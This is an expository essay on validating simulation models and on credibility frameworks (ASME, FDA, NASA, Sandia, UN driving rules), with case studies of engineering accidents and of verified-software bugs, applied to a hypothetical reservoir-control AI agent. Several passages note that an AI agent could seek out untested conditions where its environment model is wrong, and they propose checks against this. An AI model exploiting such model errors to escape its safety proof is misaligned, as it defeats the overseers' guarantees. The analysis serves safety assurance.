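V&V 20 estimates a model's error only where there is a measurement. *Estimating Modeling Errors at an Application Point Using Regression* (Peltier, Ghia and colleagues, 2025) describes a supplement in preparation that fits a trend to the error intervals at the tested points and extends it to an untested one. The interval widens to allow for uncertainty in the trend. *Validation Tools for the Assessment of Modelling Errors* (Eça, Kerkvliet and Toxopeus, 2025) tries the method on the airflow around a wing section. It uses measurements at six angles between −1 and 9 degrees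 to estimate the model's error at 0, 4 and 8 degrees, where further measurements are available to check the result. All three angles lie inside the tested range, so this tests only interpolation, while a dam's certificate depends on floods outside the tested range.

Roy and Oberkampf's wind tunnel will run at 20 megapascals (MPa), but their experiments are at 7, 10 and 12 MPa, where the area metric is 3.1, 2.89 and 2.8 K. They therefore extrapolate with a straight line, which gives 2.30 K at 20 MPa. Because they have only three points and the extrapolation is long, the 95% prediction interval extends 0.97 K to either side, and they use the upper end, 3.27 K.

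They then widen the probability box by this amount and by the 0.86 K of numerical error. The chance that the air falls below 80 K is now between 0 and 25%, with 95% confidence. The single run that predicted 85.3 K did not show this uncertainty.

The weak point is the straight line, which implies that the model gets more accurate as the pressure moves further from the tests. The air near the wall flows smoothly in all three experiments but may be turbulent at 20 MPa. Roy and Oberkampf allow for turbulence in the tunnel's effective radius, but no experiment measures how wrong the rest of the model is in turbulent flow. The 95% describes the scatter around the line, assuming the line continues. Physics may give good reasons to believe that it does, but no measurement at 20 MPa supports them. Roy and Oberkampf accept that extrapolating in this way no longer assesses the model's accuracy.

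### Whether anyone can validate a model of nature

Oreskes and colleagues go further and argue that it is impossible to verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. They use "verify" in its everyday sense, to establish as true, and object to "validate" when it implies that a model accurately represents reality.

Oreskes and colleagues argue that a model of a natural system can't be proven true, mainly because natural systems are open. A conclusion follows with certainty only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where nothing outside the stated premises can interfere. Models of groundwater or climate depend on inputs that scientists only partly know and on background assumptions that may not hold at another site. Several different models can also fit the same data, and errors in two assumptions can cancel out. A successful prediction therefore confirms a model to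 some degree but doesn't show that it is true. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that models are mainly useful for guiding further research and challenging existing beliefs.

Hydrologists have gone back to check the forecasts of groundwater models that had matched past data. In a review of five such studies, none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Typically, either the modellers had misconceived the system or conditions had changed in a way they had not foreseen. Both are structural errors in the sense used here, and more careful calibration would not have fixed them.

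The usual reply is that validation tests whether a model is accurate enough for a particular purpose, not whether it is true, so a model that everyone knows to be false can pass. Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian calibration of inexact computer models*, gives the example of a model of a falling ball that ignores air resistance. No choice of starting speed and gravity makes the model match a real ball throughout its fall, but the model can still be useful. The National Academies also judge a model by its purpose, but their chapter concedes part of the criticism. It says that nobody can justify simply declaring a model "validated", and that a proper statement has to name the quantity, the accuracy and the range of conditions.

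Oreskes and colleagues had anticipated this reply. Some scientists working on the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada had suggested that a model need only be adequate to show compliance with regulations. Oreskes and colleagues answered that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate, and asked who decides what accuracy is acceptable.

The reply seems right for most of engineering. If a firm has tested its model on 50 similar pumps and wants to design a 51st, it can largely check whether the model is adequate for that purpose. The reply is much less convincing for the reservoir's certificate or for a waste repository, where the model's purpose is to support a claim about conditions that nobody has observed. Calling the model adequate for bounding a one-in-a-million risk assumes that the model is right about those conditions, which is the point in dispute.

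### What a safety proof can take from validation

Oreskes and colleagues exempt closed systems from their argument, and a proof about an agent is a closed system. Validation can supply the proof with measured errors, but not in the form it needs. The proof needs the per-step error ε, which is a maximum over every state and action. The reservoir's V&V 20 result covers only one quantity, the total rise of the lake, in one flood under one sequence of gate settings.

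A model with 1,000 lake levels, 100 inflow rates and five gates with ten positions each has 10 billion possible combinations. Thirty years of hourly records contain 262,800 hours, so they can cover at most about 0.003% of those combinations.

Engineers can use test results to bound the error between tested conditions if they know how quickly the error can change. Suppose the error in the predicted level is at most 1 cm in tests at every metre of lake level, and changes by at most 2 cm per metre between tests. Every level in the tested range is within half a metre of a test, so the error is at most 2 cm throughout. But the limit of 2 cm per metre is a claim about the real lake at untested levels, and it would fail wherever the physics changes abruptly, such as when the water first reaches the top of a closed gate.

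Validation can refute a model more decisively than it can support one. A single well-measured flood can show, before anyone relies on the certificate, that a claimed error bound is false. Measured errors also help engineers choose a sensible safety margin and decide which experiment to pay for next. Several industries have written standards for how much of this evidence a decision requires.

Engineers can also reduce the gap between tested and actual conditions by restricting the agent. If the specification allows only lake levels and gate settings from the tested range, the agent cannot deliberately move outside it. But engineers cannot control the size of the next storm, which could still create untested conditions.

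## Standards for judging whether a model is credible enough

Validation measures some of a model's errors, but somebody still has to decide whether the tests were thorough enough for the decision at hand. Regulators and agencies have written frameworks for making that judgement. Under most of them, a model needs more evidence when a decision depends heavily on it and a wrong decision could do serious harm.

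One of the most detailed frameworks is ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling Through Verification and Validation* (V&V 40), which covers physics-based models of medical devices. The 2018 edition is still current, and its committee considers it general enough for other fields. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on it in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), its guidance for manufacturers who submit simulation results as evidence.

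### From a question to a level of risk

Pras Pathmanathan, an FDA scientist, explained the steps in the agency's 2024 webinar on the guidance. One of his examples is a metal implant that might crack under repeated loading.

1. *Question of interest.* The manufacturer states the decision that the model will inform. The question should be about the real world and fairly narrow. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, but asking whether the implant resists fatigue under the worst expected load is precise enough.
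2. *Context of use.* This is the model's role in answering the question. The manufacturer describes what the model simulates, where its main inputs come from, and whether laboratory, animal or clinical data will also count.
3. *Model influence.* This is the weight of the model relative to the other evidence. It is high if the simulation is the only evidence, and may be low if animal tests address the same question.
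4. *Decision consequence.* This is the harm that could follow from a wrong decision, from inconvenience to death. The FDA recommends considering how likely the harm is as well as how severe.
5. *Model risk.* The manufacturer combines influence and consequence, usually by looking them up in a grid.
6. *Credibility goals.* The manufacturer decides how rigorous each kind of evidence must be for a model with that level of risk.

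The manufacturer assesses model risk before testing the model, to decide how much testing is necessary. Model risk does not measure how likely the model is to be wrong.

V&V 40 divides the evidence into 23 credibility factors, including software checks, the accuracy of the measurements and the relevance of the tests to the intended use, as *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* explains. For each factor, the manufacturer lists increasingly rigorous activities and picks the level that suits the risk. For the number of test samples, for example, Pathmanathan (2024) gives three levels: a single sample, several samples but too few to be statistically relevant, and a statistically relevant number. A medium-risk model might justify the middle level.

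V&V 40 implicitly assumes that manufacturers will validate a model with well-controlled laboratory tests, which is often impossible for a model of a patient. The FDA's guidance therefore recognises eight categories of evidence, including comparisons with individual patients or whole populations and arguments that the model's assumptions are plausible. It also lets manufacturers define their own credibility factors. It recommends that they show the agency their plan before doing the work and explain afterwards why the results are adequate. A model that misses a credibility goal may still be acceptable if the manufacturer can justify relying on it.

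### One model in two roles

Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, show how the context of use changes how credible a model must be. They simulated a standard bending test for the metal plates that surgeons use to repair broken ribs. In one context, the simulation was the only evidence that adding screw holes would not weaken a plate, so the simulation's influence was high. In the other, it supplemented physical tests of newly shaped plates, so its influence was medium. The consequence was medium in both because a failed plate could injure the patient or require another operation.

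The simulation agreed with physical tests of existing plates to within 5%. It predicted that adding holes would change a plate's performance by less than 0.2%, but Park and Lee did not test any plates with extra holes. An error of up to 5% in each prediction could hide a difference much larger than 0.2%, unless the two errors mostly cancel. They may well cancel, since the plates are made of the same material and loaded in the same way. Park and Lee acknowledge that physical tests would provide complementary evidence.

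The study also shows how much the framework leaves to judgement. Park and Lee aimed for the upper levels of each factor, but accepted the lowest level for the number and range of test conditions because they examined only one condition. That choice is defensible when the question concerns a single standard bending test, but it would be much harder to defend for a dam that has to survive every kind of storm.

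### How NASA and Sandia grade a model

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), the current edition of NASA-STD-7009, grew partly out of the investigation of the Columbia space shuttle accident. It rates each use of a model on a grid, with five levels for the model's influence on a decision and five for the consequence of a wrong decision. Influence is "controlling", the highest level, when the model is the only information available. If a wrong decision could kill somebody and the model counts for at least as much as the other evidence, the use falls in the grid's red zone, where NASA expects full compliance with the standard's 43 requirements.

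NASA then grades 11 factors on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 means insufficient evidence. Five concern how developers built the model, and six concern how analysts used it to produce a particular result. Three factors in the first group have counterparts in the second, and the table combines each pair.

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data (development and use) | Informal records for some data | A full trail from all data to the real system, with acceptable accuracy |
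| Numerical verification | Informal checks of some features | Reliable checks of the whole program, with all errors within requirements |
| Validation | A sound concept for the problem | Agreement with the real system for all outputs, over its full operating range |
| Fit with earlier uses | First use, or major differences from earlier ones | Nearly identical to earlier uses and within the validation domain |
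| Uncertainty | A list of sources, with a qualitative assessment | Statistical analysis of the combined effect of all known sources |
| Sensitivity of the results | Qualitative estimates | Known for most parameters |
| Technical review (development and use) | Favourable informal review by colleagues | Favourable independent review, including an independent evaluation of the evidence |
| Management (development and use) | Informal processes | Controlled processes that improve through measurement |

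A factor reaches a level only if it meets every condition for that level. NASA advises against combining the scores, because the factors are largely independent. This is sensible, since an average would let excellent record-keeping make up for a lack of validation.

Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, uses a similar scheme called the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM). The original 2007 version has six elements, each with four levels: geometric detail, the physics in the model, code verification, solution verification, validation, and the analysis of uncertainty and sensitivity.

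| Level | Typical evidence | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Individual judgement | Early exploration |
| 1 | Some informal assessment | Preliminary design |
| 2 | Some formal assessment and internal review | Support for approving a high-consequence system |
| 3 | Formal assessment and independent review of essentially everything | Approval based mainly on the model |

The PCMM limits how far good validation can compensate for poor numerical work. A model's scores for validation and uncertainty can be at most two levels above the lower of its two numerical verification scores. If nobody has estimated the numerical error in its results, even an excellent match with experiments can score no higher than level 2. The rule makes sense because numerical errors can make a bad model match an experiment by accident.

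A higher PCMM score does not necessarily mean more accurate predictions. Suppose analysts vary weld strength in a simulation for the first time and find that it has a large effect. The uncertainty score may rise from 0 to 1 because users now know more about how uncertain the predictions are, even though the predictions are no more accurate. Accordingly, in *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, Hills, Witkowski and colleagues describe the PCMM as a tool for collecting expert judgements about how complete the modelling work is.

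### The reservoir under V&V 40

The question of interest is whether the chance of overtopping within a year is at most one in a million when the reservoir agent controls the gates. The context of use is a formal proof that takes every transition probability from the environment model.

Model influence is at its highest because the main evidence of safety is the proof, which takes the model as a premise and so doesn't count as separate evidence. Operating experience adds little, since ten years without overtopping would show with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 26%, assuming the risk is the same every year. The decision consequence is also at its highest, because a dam failure could kill people downstream. Model risk is therefore as high as the framework allows, and the owner should aim for the most rigorous level of every credibility factor.

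Engineers can meet some of those goals by checking the program thoroughly, tracing the inflow records to their gauges and paying independent reviewers to repeat the analysis. But they cannot get data on a statistically relevant number of extreme floods. Level 4 validation on NASA's scale would require measurements throughout the dam's operating range, which includes storms larger than any on record. The first certificate of its kind would also get only level 1 for its fit with earlier uses, however well the engineers had built the model.

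The owner can reduce the decision's dependence on the model. An independently built second model would lower the first model's influence from "controlling" to "significant" in NASA's scheme, if its results were credible. The decision would still be in the red zone because lives are at stake. The owner could also narrow the claim, for example by certifying the agent only for floods up to the largest on record and leaving larger ones to human operators. The validation evidence would then match the claim more closely, but somebody would have to show separately that the operators could handle the larger floods.

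The reservoir model also does not fit neatly within the scope of the medical frameworks. The FDA's guidance covers models based on physics or other first principles, including the first-principles parts of mixed models, but excludes stand-alone statistical and machine-learning models. The reservoir's storage equation is basic physics, but its inflow probabilities come from a statistical fit. If applied literally to the dam, the guidance would cover the storage equation, which engineers trust most, but not the inflow probabilities, on which the one-in-a-million figure most depends.

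### Rules for self-driving cars and AI models

Regulators of self-driving cars face a problem closer to that of AI agents, because manufacturers use simulation to test a controller that acts without a human driver. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of them covers the approval of passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as UN Regulation 185.

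According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a companion UN regulation requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and road tests. They must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft global regulation requires manufacturers to show that their test methods, including simulation tools, are credible. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, also requires a credibility assessment for simulation tools.

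Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that the new rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers therefore have considerable room to argue that a simulator is good enough for its purpose. The required track tests are an important check on that argument. In Fremont and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, a track run was unsafe in a case the simulator had classed as safe.

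The FDA has also proposed a framework for AI models that produce evidence about drugs and biological products, rather than devices, in the draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). According to Craven (2025), in *AI in drug development*, it keeps the question of interest, context of use, model influence and decision consequence. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, according to the vendor IntuitionLabs. The company's summary says that monitoring should match the model's risk and that a change in how people use a model can require a new risk assessment. A similar rule would suit the reservoir, because an update to the agent can take the lake into conditions that engineers have never tested.

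### Grades and error bounds

These frameworks are useful because they make gaps hard to overlook. If a report rates a dam model at level 4 for numerical verification but level 2 for validation, the dam's owner can see that further spending should go to validation. The frameworks also lead engineers to put less effort into a model for planning irrigation than into one used to protect a town.

However, these frameworks produce grades, and no set of grades implies the bound on per-step error that the proof needs. ASME says that V&V 40 is not a quantitative method. NASA's scale grades the results and the rigour of the work behind them, and NASA (2010) explained that it "does not purport to measure credibility".

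The top grade also covers claims of very different difficulty. Engineers would need about 300 years of operation without an overtopping to show directly, with 95% confidence, that a dam's yearly chance of overtopping is below one in 100. They might collect those years from many similar dams. To show that the chance is below one in a million, they would need about three million years. Both claims concern the same harm and could depend equally on a model, so they would have the same model risk and the same goals. A framework for safety proofs would have to require more evidence for stronger claims.

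There is little published evidence on whether different assessors would give the same model the same grades. Disagreement seems likely, because the levels depend on words such as "sufficient" and "representative". Sandia's scheme also relies on people who know the project well to assign the scores, and they may be reluctant to give their own work a low one. The schemes also use different scales, so *Experimental and computational evaluation of knee implant wear and creep* had to convert V&V 40's two to four levels per factor to a five-level scheme from the FDA before concluding that its model was credible for low-to-medium-risk uses. NASA's centres disagreed about whether to have a standard of this kind at all, and five of the ten objected when the agency asked them in 2008 about adopting the proposed one.

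The most important limitation of these frameworks for AI agents is that they were not designed for a system that searches for a model's weak points. Credibility factors such as the range of test conditions are based on the tests that engineers chose, so a model can score highly without being tested in the conditions the agent will seek out.

The FDA's approach of letting applicants define their own factors suggests a partial remedy. The reservoir's owner could add a factor for how well the tests account for the agent's search, with three levels:

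- **Low.** Engineers test the model only on records from earlier operators.
- **Medium.** They also test it in the conditions that the agent visits most often and those in which it comes closest to overtopping the dam.
- **High.** They also take the two precautions described earlier, which are to check the final policy on an independent model and to report the number of rejected policies.

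## Engineering accidents after a trusted simulation

NASA's standard for models grew partly out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, when engineers relied on formulas far outside their tested range. Columbia is one of five accidents between 1991 and 2023 whose records show what a trusted model predicted, what engineers had tested and how far the outcome differed from the prediction. In each, people made a safety decision that depended on a model, though none involved an AI agent.

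### Sleipner A

Sleipner A was a gas platform with a hollow concrete base, 110 metres high, designed to stand on the bed of the North Sea. On August 23, 1991, its builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering the floating base in a fjord near Stavanger so that the deck could float into place above it. When the base was about 5 metres short of the planned depth, a wall cracked and water came in faster than the pumps could remove it. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) recounts that the 22 people on board got off and the base sank in 18 minutes. The total loss was about $700 million.

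The base was a cluster of 24 large cells. Where their walls met, they enclosed small triangular spaces called tricells, which were open at the top and filled with seawater as the base went down. The water pushed outwards on the tricell walls, and one of them failed.

The designers had calculated the forces with finite-element analysis, which divides a structure into small blocks, calculates the forces at their corners and estimates the values in between. Their blocks were too large around the tricells, so the analysis underestimated the shear, the force that pushes one part of a wall sideways past the next. The usual figure is 47%, though Wackers gives 43%. At 47%, the real shear was almost 1.9 times the calculated shear.

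The designers also overestimated how much shear the wall could take. They used a formula from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) explains that this formula overstated how much the compression along the wall added to its shear strength. The formula predicted that the wall would fail under the pressure of 120 metres of water. The wall needed to withstand 70 metres but failed at about 65. When Collins and colleagues reanalysed the wall with software based on their own experiments on reinforced concrete, the first run predicted failure at 62 metres.

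The software checked several thousand places on the structure under several hundred loads and listed the critical ones, which engineers could then check by hand. Because of the two errors, it underestimated the shear and overestimated the strength, and so left the ends of the tricell walls off the list. The engineers' manual check therefore depended on the model, since the model's results determined which places they would check. An AI system that selects the parts of an environment model for human experts to audit could cause the same problem.

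Norwegian Contractors had good reason for confidence after building eleven platforms of this type, but that record was weaker evidence for Sleipner A than it seemed. The company was responsible for the overall structural analysis for the first time and used a different program from the one used on earlier platforms. The tricells also differed. Those on the earlier Gullfaks platforms had closed tops and pipes that let the builders control the water pressure inside, while Sleipner A's had an open hole.

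Wackers argues that the designers made no error, at least by the standards they were working to. They found that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness, so they filled in the corners with concrete to shorten them. This cut the number of elements across each wall from six to four, but they judged that this would not affect the simulation's accuracy. Colleagues considered it a smart solution, and it passed reviews by the company, its client and an outside verifier. Wackers concludes that investigators constructed the "error" afterwards, when they already knew where the wall had broken.

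This is a reasonable defence of the engineers, but it makes the accident more worrying for anyone relying on a model. Competent people followed accepted practice and still got the shear wrong by almost half, so there was no clear violation for an auditor to look for.

Wackers also describes how the team slimmed the design, reasoning that with an accurate tool, it was wasteful to make walls thicker than necessary. Collins and colleagues mention outer walls specified at 490 mm instead of 500. This resembles the optimizer's curse, because designers who remove concrete wherever the model predicts spare strength will remove too much where the model overestimates strength.

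Refining the mesh, as described earlier for the wind tunnel, would probably have exposed the error in the shear, which the original project's expensive formal quality assurance had missed. Collins and colleagues also recommend simple hand calculations, and the replacement base supports their advice. Correcting the software would have taken too long, so engineers designed the new base with methods from the slide-rule era. By the time the new computer results arrived, the design was complete and most of the base had been built. Norwegian Contractors also tested eight full-scale sections, which confirmed the cause of the accident, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

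### Columbia

On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's external fuel tank and hit the left wing. During the shuttle's roughly two weeks in orbit, engineers estimated the damage and concluded that it was survivable. The shuttle broke up on its return, and the crew died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) examined Crater, the formula engineers used to estimate how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Crater calculates this from the debris's size, density and speed and the properties of the tile. Engineers had fitted it to tests with projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times the volume of the largest test projectile. One of the sizes engineers considered during the flight was 640 times that projectile's volume.

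The foam's speed, density and ratio of length to width were all within the formula's limits, but its diameter was 6 inches and the limit was 2. A formula like this will produce a depth for any diameter, even one outside its limits. Nobody had tested larger pieces because engineers did not believe that such large debris could hit the shuttle. Yet three months earlier, on a flight in October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had struck one of the booster rockets.

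Crater predicted that the foam would penetrate deeper than the full thickness of the tile, exposing the aluminium frame to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this because they regarded Crater as conservative, since it had predicted too much damage in tests with small projectiles, and because it did not account for a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. Both facts were true, but the first was evidence only about small projectiles. According to the CAIB, nobody knew how precise Crater was outside its tested range. A claim that a model is conservative is also validated only for the conditions tested, which here did not include large pieces of foam.

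The most important warning concerned the wing's leading edge rather than the tiles. The fatal damage was a breach there, according to the board's executive summary, which Spaceflight Now reproduced. The leading edge was made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon, so the engineers used a similar formula that had been calibrated with small pieces of ice in 1984. It indicated that debris would break through at impact angles above 15 degrees. In the one scenario where the foam hit the leading edge, the angle was 21 degrees.

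The engineers reasoned that foam would do less damage than ice because it is less dense, and they judged that the leading edge would survive an impact at up to 21 degrees. The direction of that adjustment was plausible, but they had no measurement to show that it was large enough. Some of them were uncomfortable with it, but nobody analyzed the leading edge further, and the managers in charge of the flight never received a full account of the assumptions.

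This error is hard to quantify because the engineers concluded only that the leading edge would hold, and it didn't. Impact tests with large pieces of foam before the flight could have corrected their mistake. Photographs of the wing taken during the flight might have revealed the damage without any model. The engineers wanted these photographs, but managers dismissed three requests for them.

### X-43A

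The X-43A was a small uncrewed NASA aircraft for testing engines at more than five times the speed of sound. To reach that speed, it rode on the front of a booster adapted from the Pegasus rocket. A B-52 bomber released the first one over the Pacific on June 2, 2001. After about 11.5 seconds, the booster began to roll from side to side 2.5 times a second, in ever larger swings. At 13 seconds the motor that turned the rudder stalled, and half a second later a fin broke off. Safety officers destroyed the vehicle less than a minute into the flight.

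The X-43A Mishap Investigation Board's *Report of Findings X-43A Mishap* (2003) attributes the accident to models that overstated the vehicle's stability. Engineers measure this stability by the gain margin, which is how much more strongly the control system could react before its corrections made the vehicle's swings grow instead of shrink. They express it in decibels, where 6 decibels is a factor of about 2.

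| Roll control | Gain margin | Equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the flight | 8 decibels | 2.5 |
| Requirement | 6 decibels | 2.0 |
| Prediction from the corrected models | Less than 2 decibels | Less than 1.3 |

Even the corrected models predicted a stable flight. The simulation reproduced the accident only when investigators also varied its uncertain parameters, including those for the aerodynamics and the fins.

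The investigators considered 613 possible faults and found that eleven had contributed to the loss, none of them large enough to cause it alone. The mechanism that moved the fins was more flexible than its model. Somebody had entered wind tunnel data incorrectly, and engineers had misread other wind tunnel results because they had too few measurements. The modeling also omitted changes that heat protection had made to the vehicle's outer shape.

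Some of these models came from Pegasus, which had flown in gentler conditions. The B-52 could carry only a limited weight, so the X-43A's booster followed a lower path than Pegasus, through denser air. Near the speed of sound, the pressure of the oncoming air was 650 pounds per square foot, compared with about 300 on a typical Pegasus flight.

The investigators needed new wind tunnel tests and mechanical tests of the fin system to explain the accident. The project could have done the same tests before the flight and varied several uncertain values at once to check whether any margin remained. NASA spent two years correcting the problems, and the next X-43A flew successfully in March 2004.

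### Two landers with the wrong altitude

The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander reached Mars on October 19, 2016. Its designers had relied on a simulator that combined models of the atmosphere, parachute, sensors and other parts, and they ran it many times with random variations. *ExoMars 2016*, the agency's inquiry report (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), describes the simulator as the only tool for checking the whole landing beforehand.

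The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound and swung the lander around faster than its rotation sensor could measure. At such speeds, a parachute's open area grows and shrinks rapidly. The simulator did not include this effect, and the inquiry found that the effect alone could explain the rapid swings. Wind tunnel tests and flights by NASA had already shown motion this violent. After the accident, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the landing with its own, more detailed parachute model, and the rotation exceeded the sensor's limit in many runs.

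The designers' own simulations had shown that rotation rates above 150 degrees per second were possible, but nobody worked out what would happen if the worst conditions occurred together. They had also planned a high-altitude drop test but cancelled it. The inquiry concluded that the test would not have revealed the problem, because the parachute would have opened below the speed of sound.

The swinging led to a crash because of a second mistake. When the sensor reached its limit, it raised a warning flag, and while the flag was up, the software treated the lander as turning steadily at the maximum rate. The designers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, which would have added an error of only 3 degrees even at 200 degrees per second. But the flag stayed up much longer, and the software's estimate of the lander's orientation ended up about 165 degrees wrong, as if the lander were almost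 upside down.

The software calculated altitude by multiplying the radar distance by the cosine of the lander's estimated tilt. The cosine of the estimated 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a lander 3.7 km above the ground would appear to be about 3.6 km below it. The software released the parachute and fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, as ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports. The lander then fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at an estimated 540 km/h.

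Several inexpensive checks could have prevented this. Nobody tested the sensor at its limit after delivery, and such a test would have shown how long the flag lasted. Tolker-Nielsen also recommends that landing software reject impossible values, such as a negative altitude or a fall of several kilometres in one second.

Seven years later, a lander on the Moon failed in a similar way. The Japanese company ispace had planned to land its Hakuto-R Mission 1 spacecraft on a flat plain, AP reported, but moved the target to a crater. It made the change after its main design review in February 2021. According to ispace (2023), the measured altitude rose sharply when the lander passed over the crater's rim, a cliff about 3 km high. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the altimeter from then on.

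The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned, but it was still about 5 km above the surface when its software estimated its altitude as zero. It kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out, and then fell. ispace had run numerous landing simulations, but they did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. Simulating the approach over the actual crater rim would probably have exposed the problem, at little cost compared with the mission.

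The software in both landers detected that the altimeter disagreed with its own estimates, and the designers had expected any such disagreement to come from an altimeter error. The altimeter was right both times. Hakuto-R's software ignored its readings. Schiaparelli's software kept using them, because the lander could not land without radar, but combined them with an incorrect estimate of the lander's tilt. Designers therefore need a way to work out whether the model or the measurement is wrong, as well as a way to detect that they disagree.

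### Comparing the errors

The table classifies the accidents by the error that contributed most, although all of them had several causes.

| Accident | Main type of error | Predicted and actual result | Check that could have caught it | Would a larger margin have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipner A | Numerical error, combined with an inaccurate strength formula | Wall fails at 120 m of water; failed at about 65 m | Finer mesh or hand calculation | Probably, with more steel in the right place |
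| Columbia | Use outside the validation domain | Leading edge survives; foam breached it | Impact tests with large foam, or photographs | No, because engineers had argued away the warnings |
| X-43A | Many parameter errors and some omitted features | Gain margin of 8 decibels; under 2 after corrections, and the vehicle lost control | New wind tunnel and fin tests, with several numbers varied at once | Probably |
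| Schiaparelli | Structural error in the parachute model, and a wrong duration for the sensor's flag | Rotation within the sensor's limit; it exceeded the limit, and the estimated orientation was 165° wrong | Worst-case analysis and a test of the sensor at its limit | Probably, with a sensor that could measure faster rotation |
| Hakuto-R | Simulations that did not adequately cover the new terrain | Touchdown; the lander was still about 5 km up | Simulation of the new route | Only by accepting more faulty readings |

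Some of these labels are debatable. The Hakuto-R terrain error could count as parametric, because the simulator needed different elevations, or as structural, because the simulations did not prepare the software for a cliff.

The Sleipner mesh is the clearest case of an error that checking the calculation could have exposed. Preventing the other accidents would have required somebody to measure something new or notice that conditions had changed, even with a formal proof. For example, a proof covering every parachute motion in Schiaparelli's simulator would still have left out the motion that occurred on Mars.

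A larger margin helps most when the model includes the right quantity but gets its size wrong. Even then, the required margin can be large. Sleipner's strength formula overestimated the pressure the wall could withstand by a factor of about 1.8, and correcting the X-43A's models cut its gain margin by a factor of at least 2. A safety factor of 1.5, the example Collins and colleagues use for Sleipner, would not have covered either error.

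Sleipner's designers also could not add margin simply by making every wall thicker, because the base had to float and stay upright. But Collins and colleagues calculated that the tricell wall could have withstood about another 20 metres of water if the designers had continued one set of steel bars higher up the wall, or made another set half a metre longer. That would have raised the wall's capacity from the 62 metres estimated in the reanalysis to about 82 metres, enough for the lowering. The extra steel would have been cheap, but the designers would have needed to know where to put it.

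With a wider margin, Hakuto-R's software would have accepted larger jumps in altitude. These would have included the real jump at the cliff, but also some of the faulty readings that the filter was supposed to reject. Keeping the reservoir a little below the crest would do little to protect against a sudden release from the upstream dam.

### Why accidents cannot give a failure rate

These cases show how trusted models fail, but they don't give a failure rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many times engineers relied on a simulation and nothing went wrong, and those uses mostly go unreported.

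Even the record of failures is incomplete. Nobody died in the Sleipner accident and it caused no environmental damage, so there was no public inquiry. Wackers notes that the main technical reports stayed confidential until the companies settled their legal dispute in 1997. Accidents that cost less, or that a company can keep to itself, may never lead to a public report.

A successful outcome doesn't show that the model was right. Tolker-Nielsen writes that if Schiaparelli's warning flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded, and the other root causes would probably never have been discovered. Engineers could then have cited the landing as evidence for a parachute model that was badly wrong.

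## Verified software that failed through its assumptions

Safety proofs should work best for software, because a program interacts mostly with things that people designed and documented. Proofs have prevented many software faults, but the faults that remain tend to occur where the proved program interacts with something the proof doesn't cover.

### Sixteen bugs in three proved systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers so that the service continues if one crashes. The computers follow a protocol, a set of rules for agreeing on the data even when messages arrive late or machines fail. These protocols are notoriously hard to implement. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each with a machine-checked proof that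 its code followed its protocol.

Each proof relied on a specification, the verification tools, and a "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the program to the network and the disk. The developers had to assume how that layer would respond to the program, and those assumptions were their environment model.

The study took more than eight months. Fonseca and colleagues read the code and its documentation, looked for assumptions that might be false, and checked whether bugs from one system, or from well-known unproved systems, also occurred in the others. They also built a tool that disturbs a running program in ways that real networks and operating systems allow. It duplicates and reorders messages, cuts disk writes off halfway, and returns occasional errors. They found 16 bugs:

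| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer: communication | 5 | Chapar assumed a reliable network but used one that can lose or repeat messages |
| Shim layer: disk | 3 | Verdi assumed that a crash could not leave a log entry half written |
| Shim layer: resource limits | 3 | Verdi assumed that a message could be any size |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed the system to carry out one request twice |
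| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

Chapar's proof was meant to ensure that nobody sees an effect without its cause. Suppose one user writes "NA" and then replaces it with "Request", and a second user reads the request and writes "Reply". If the network delivers the "NA" message a second time, Chapar applies it again, and a third user sees the reply but no request. Chapar's developers answered, correctly, that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as their model requires.

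One of Verdi's crashes happened in code generated from a verified function. When a computer more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, the function that lists the missing entries ran out of working memory. The proof covered which entries the function returns, but not how much memory it needs. The computer catching up could crash the others one after another until the whole system was down.

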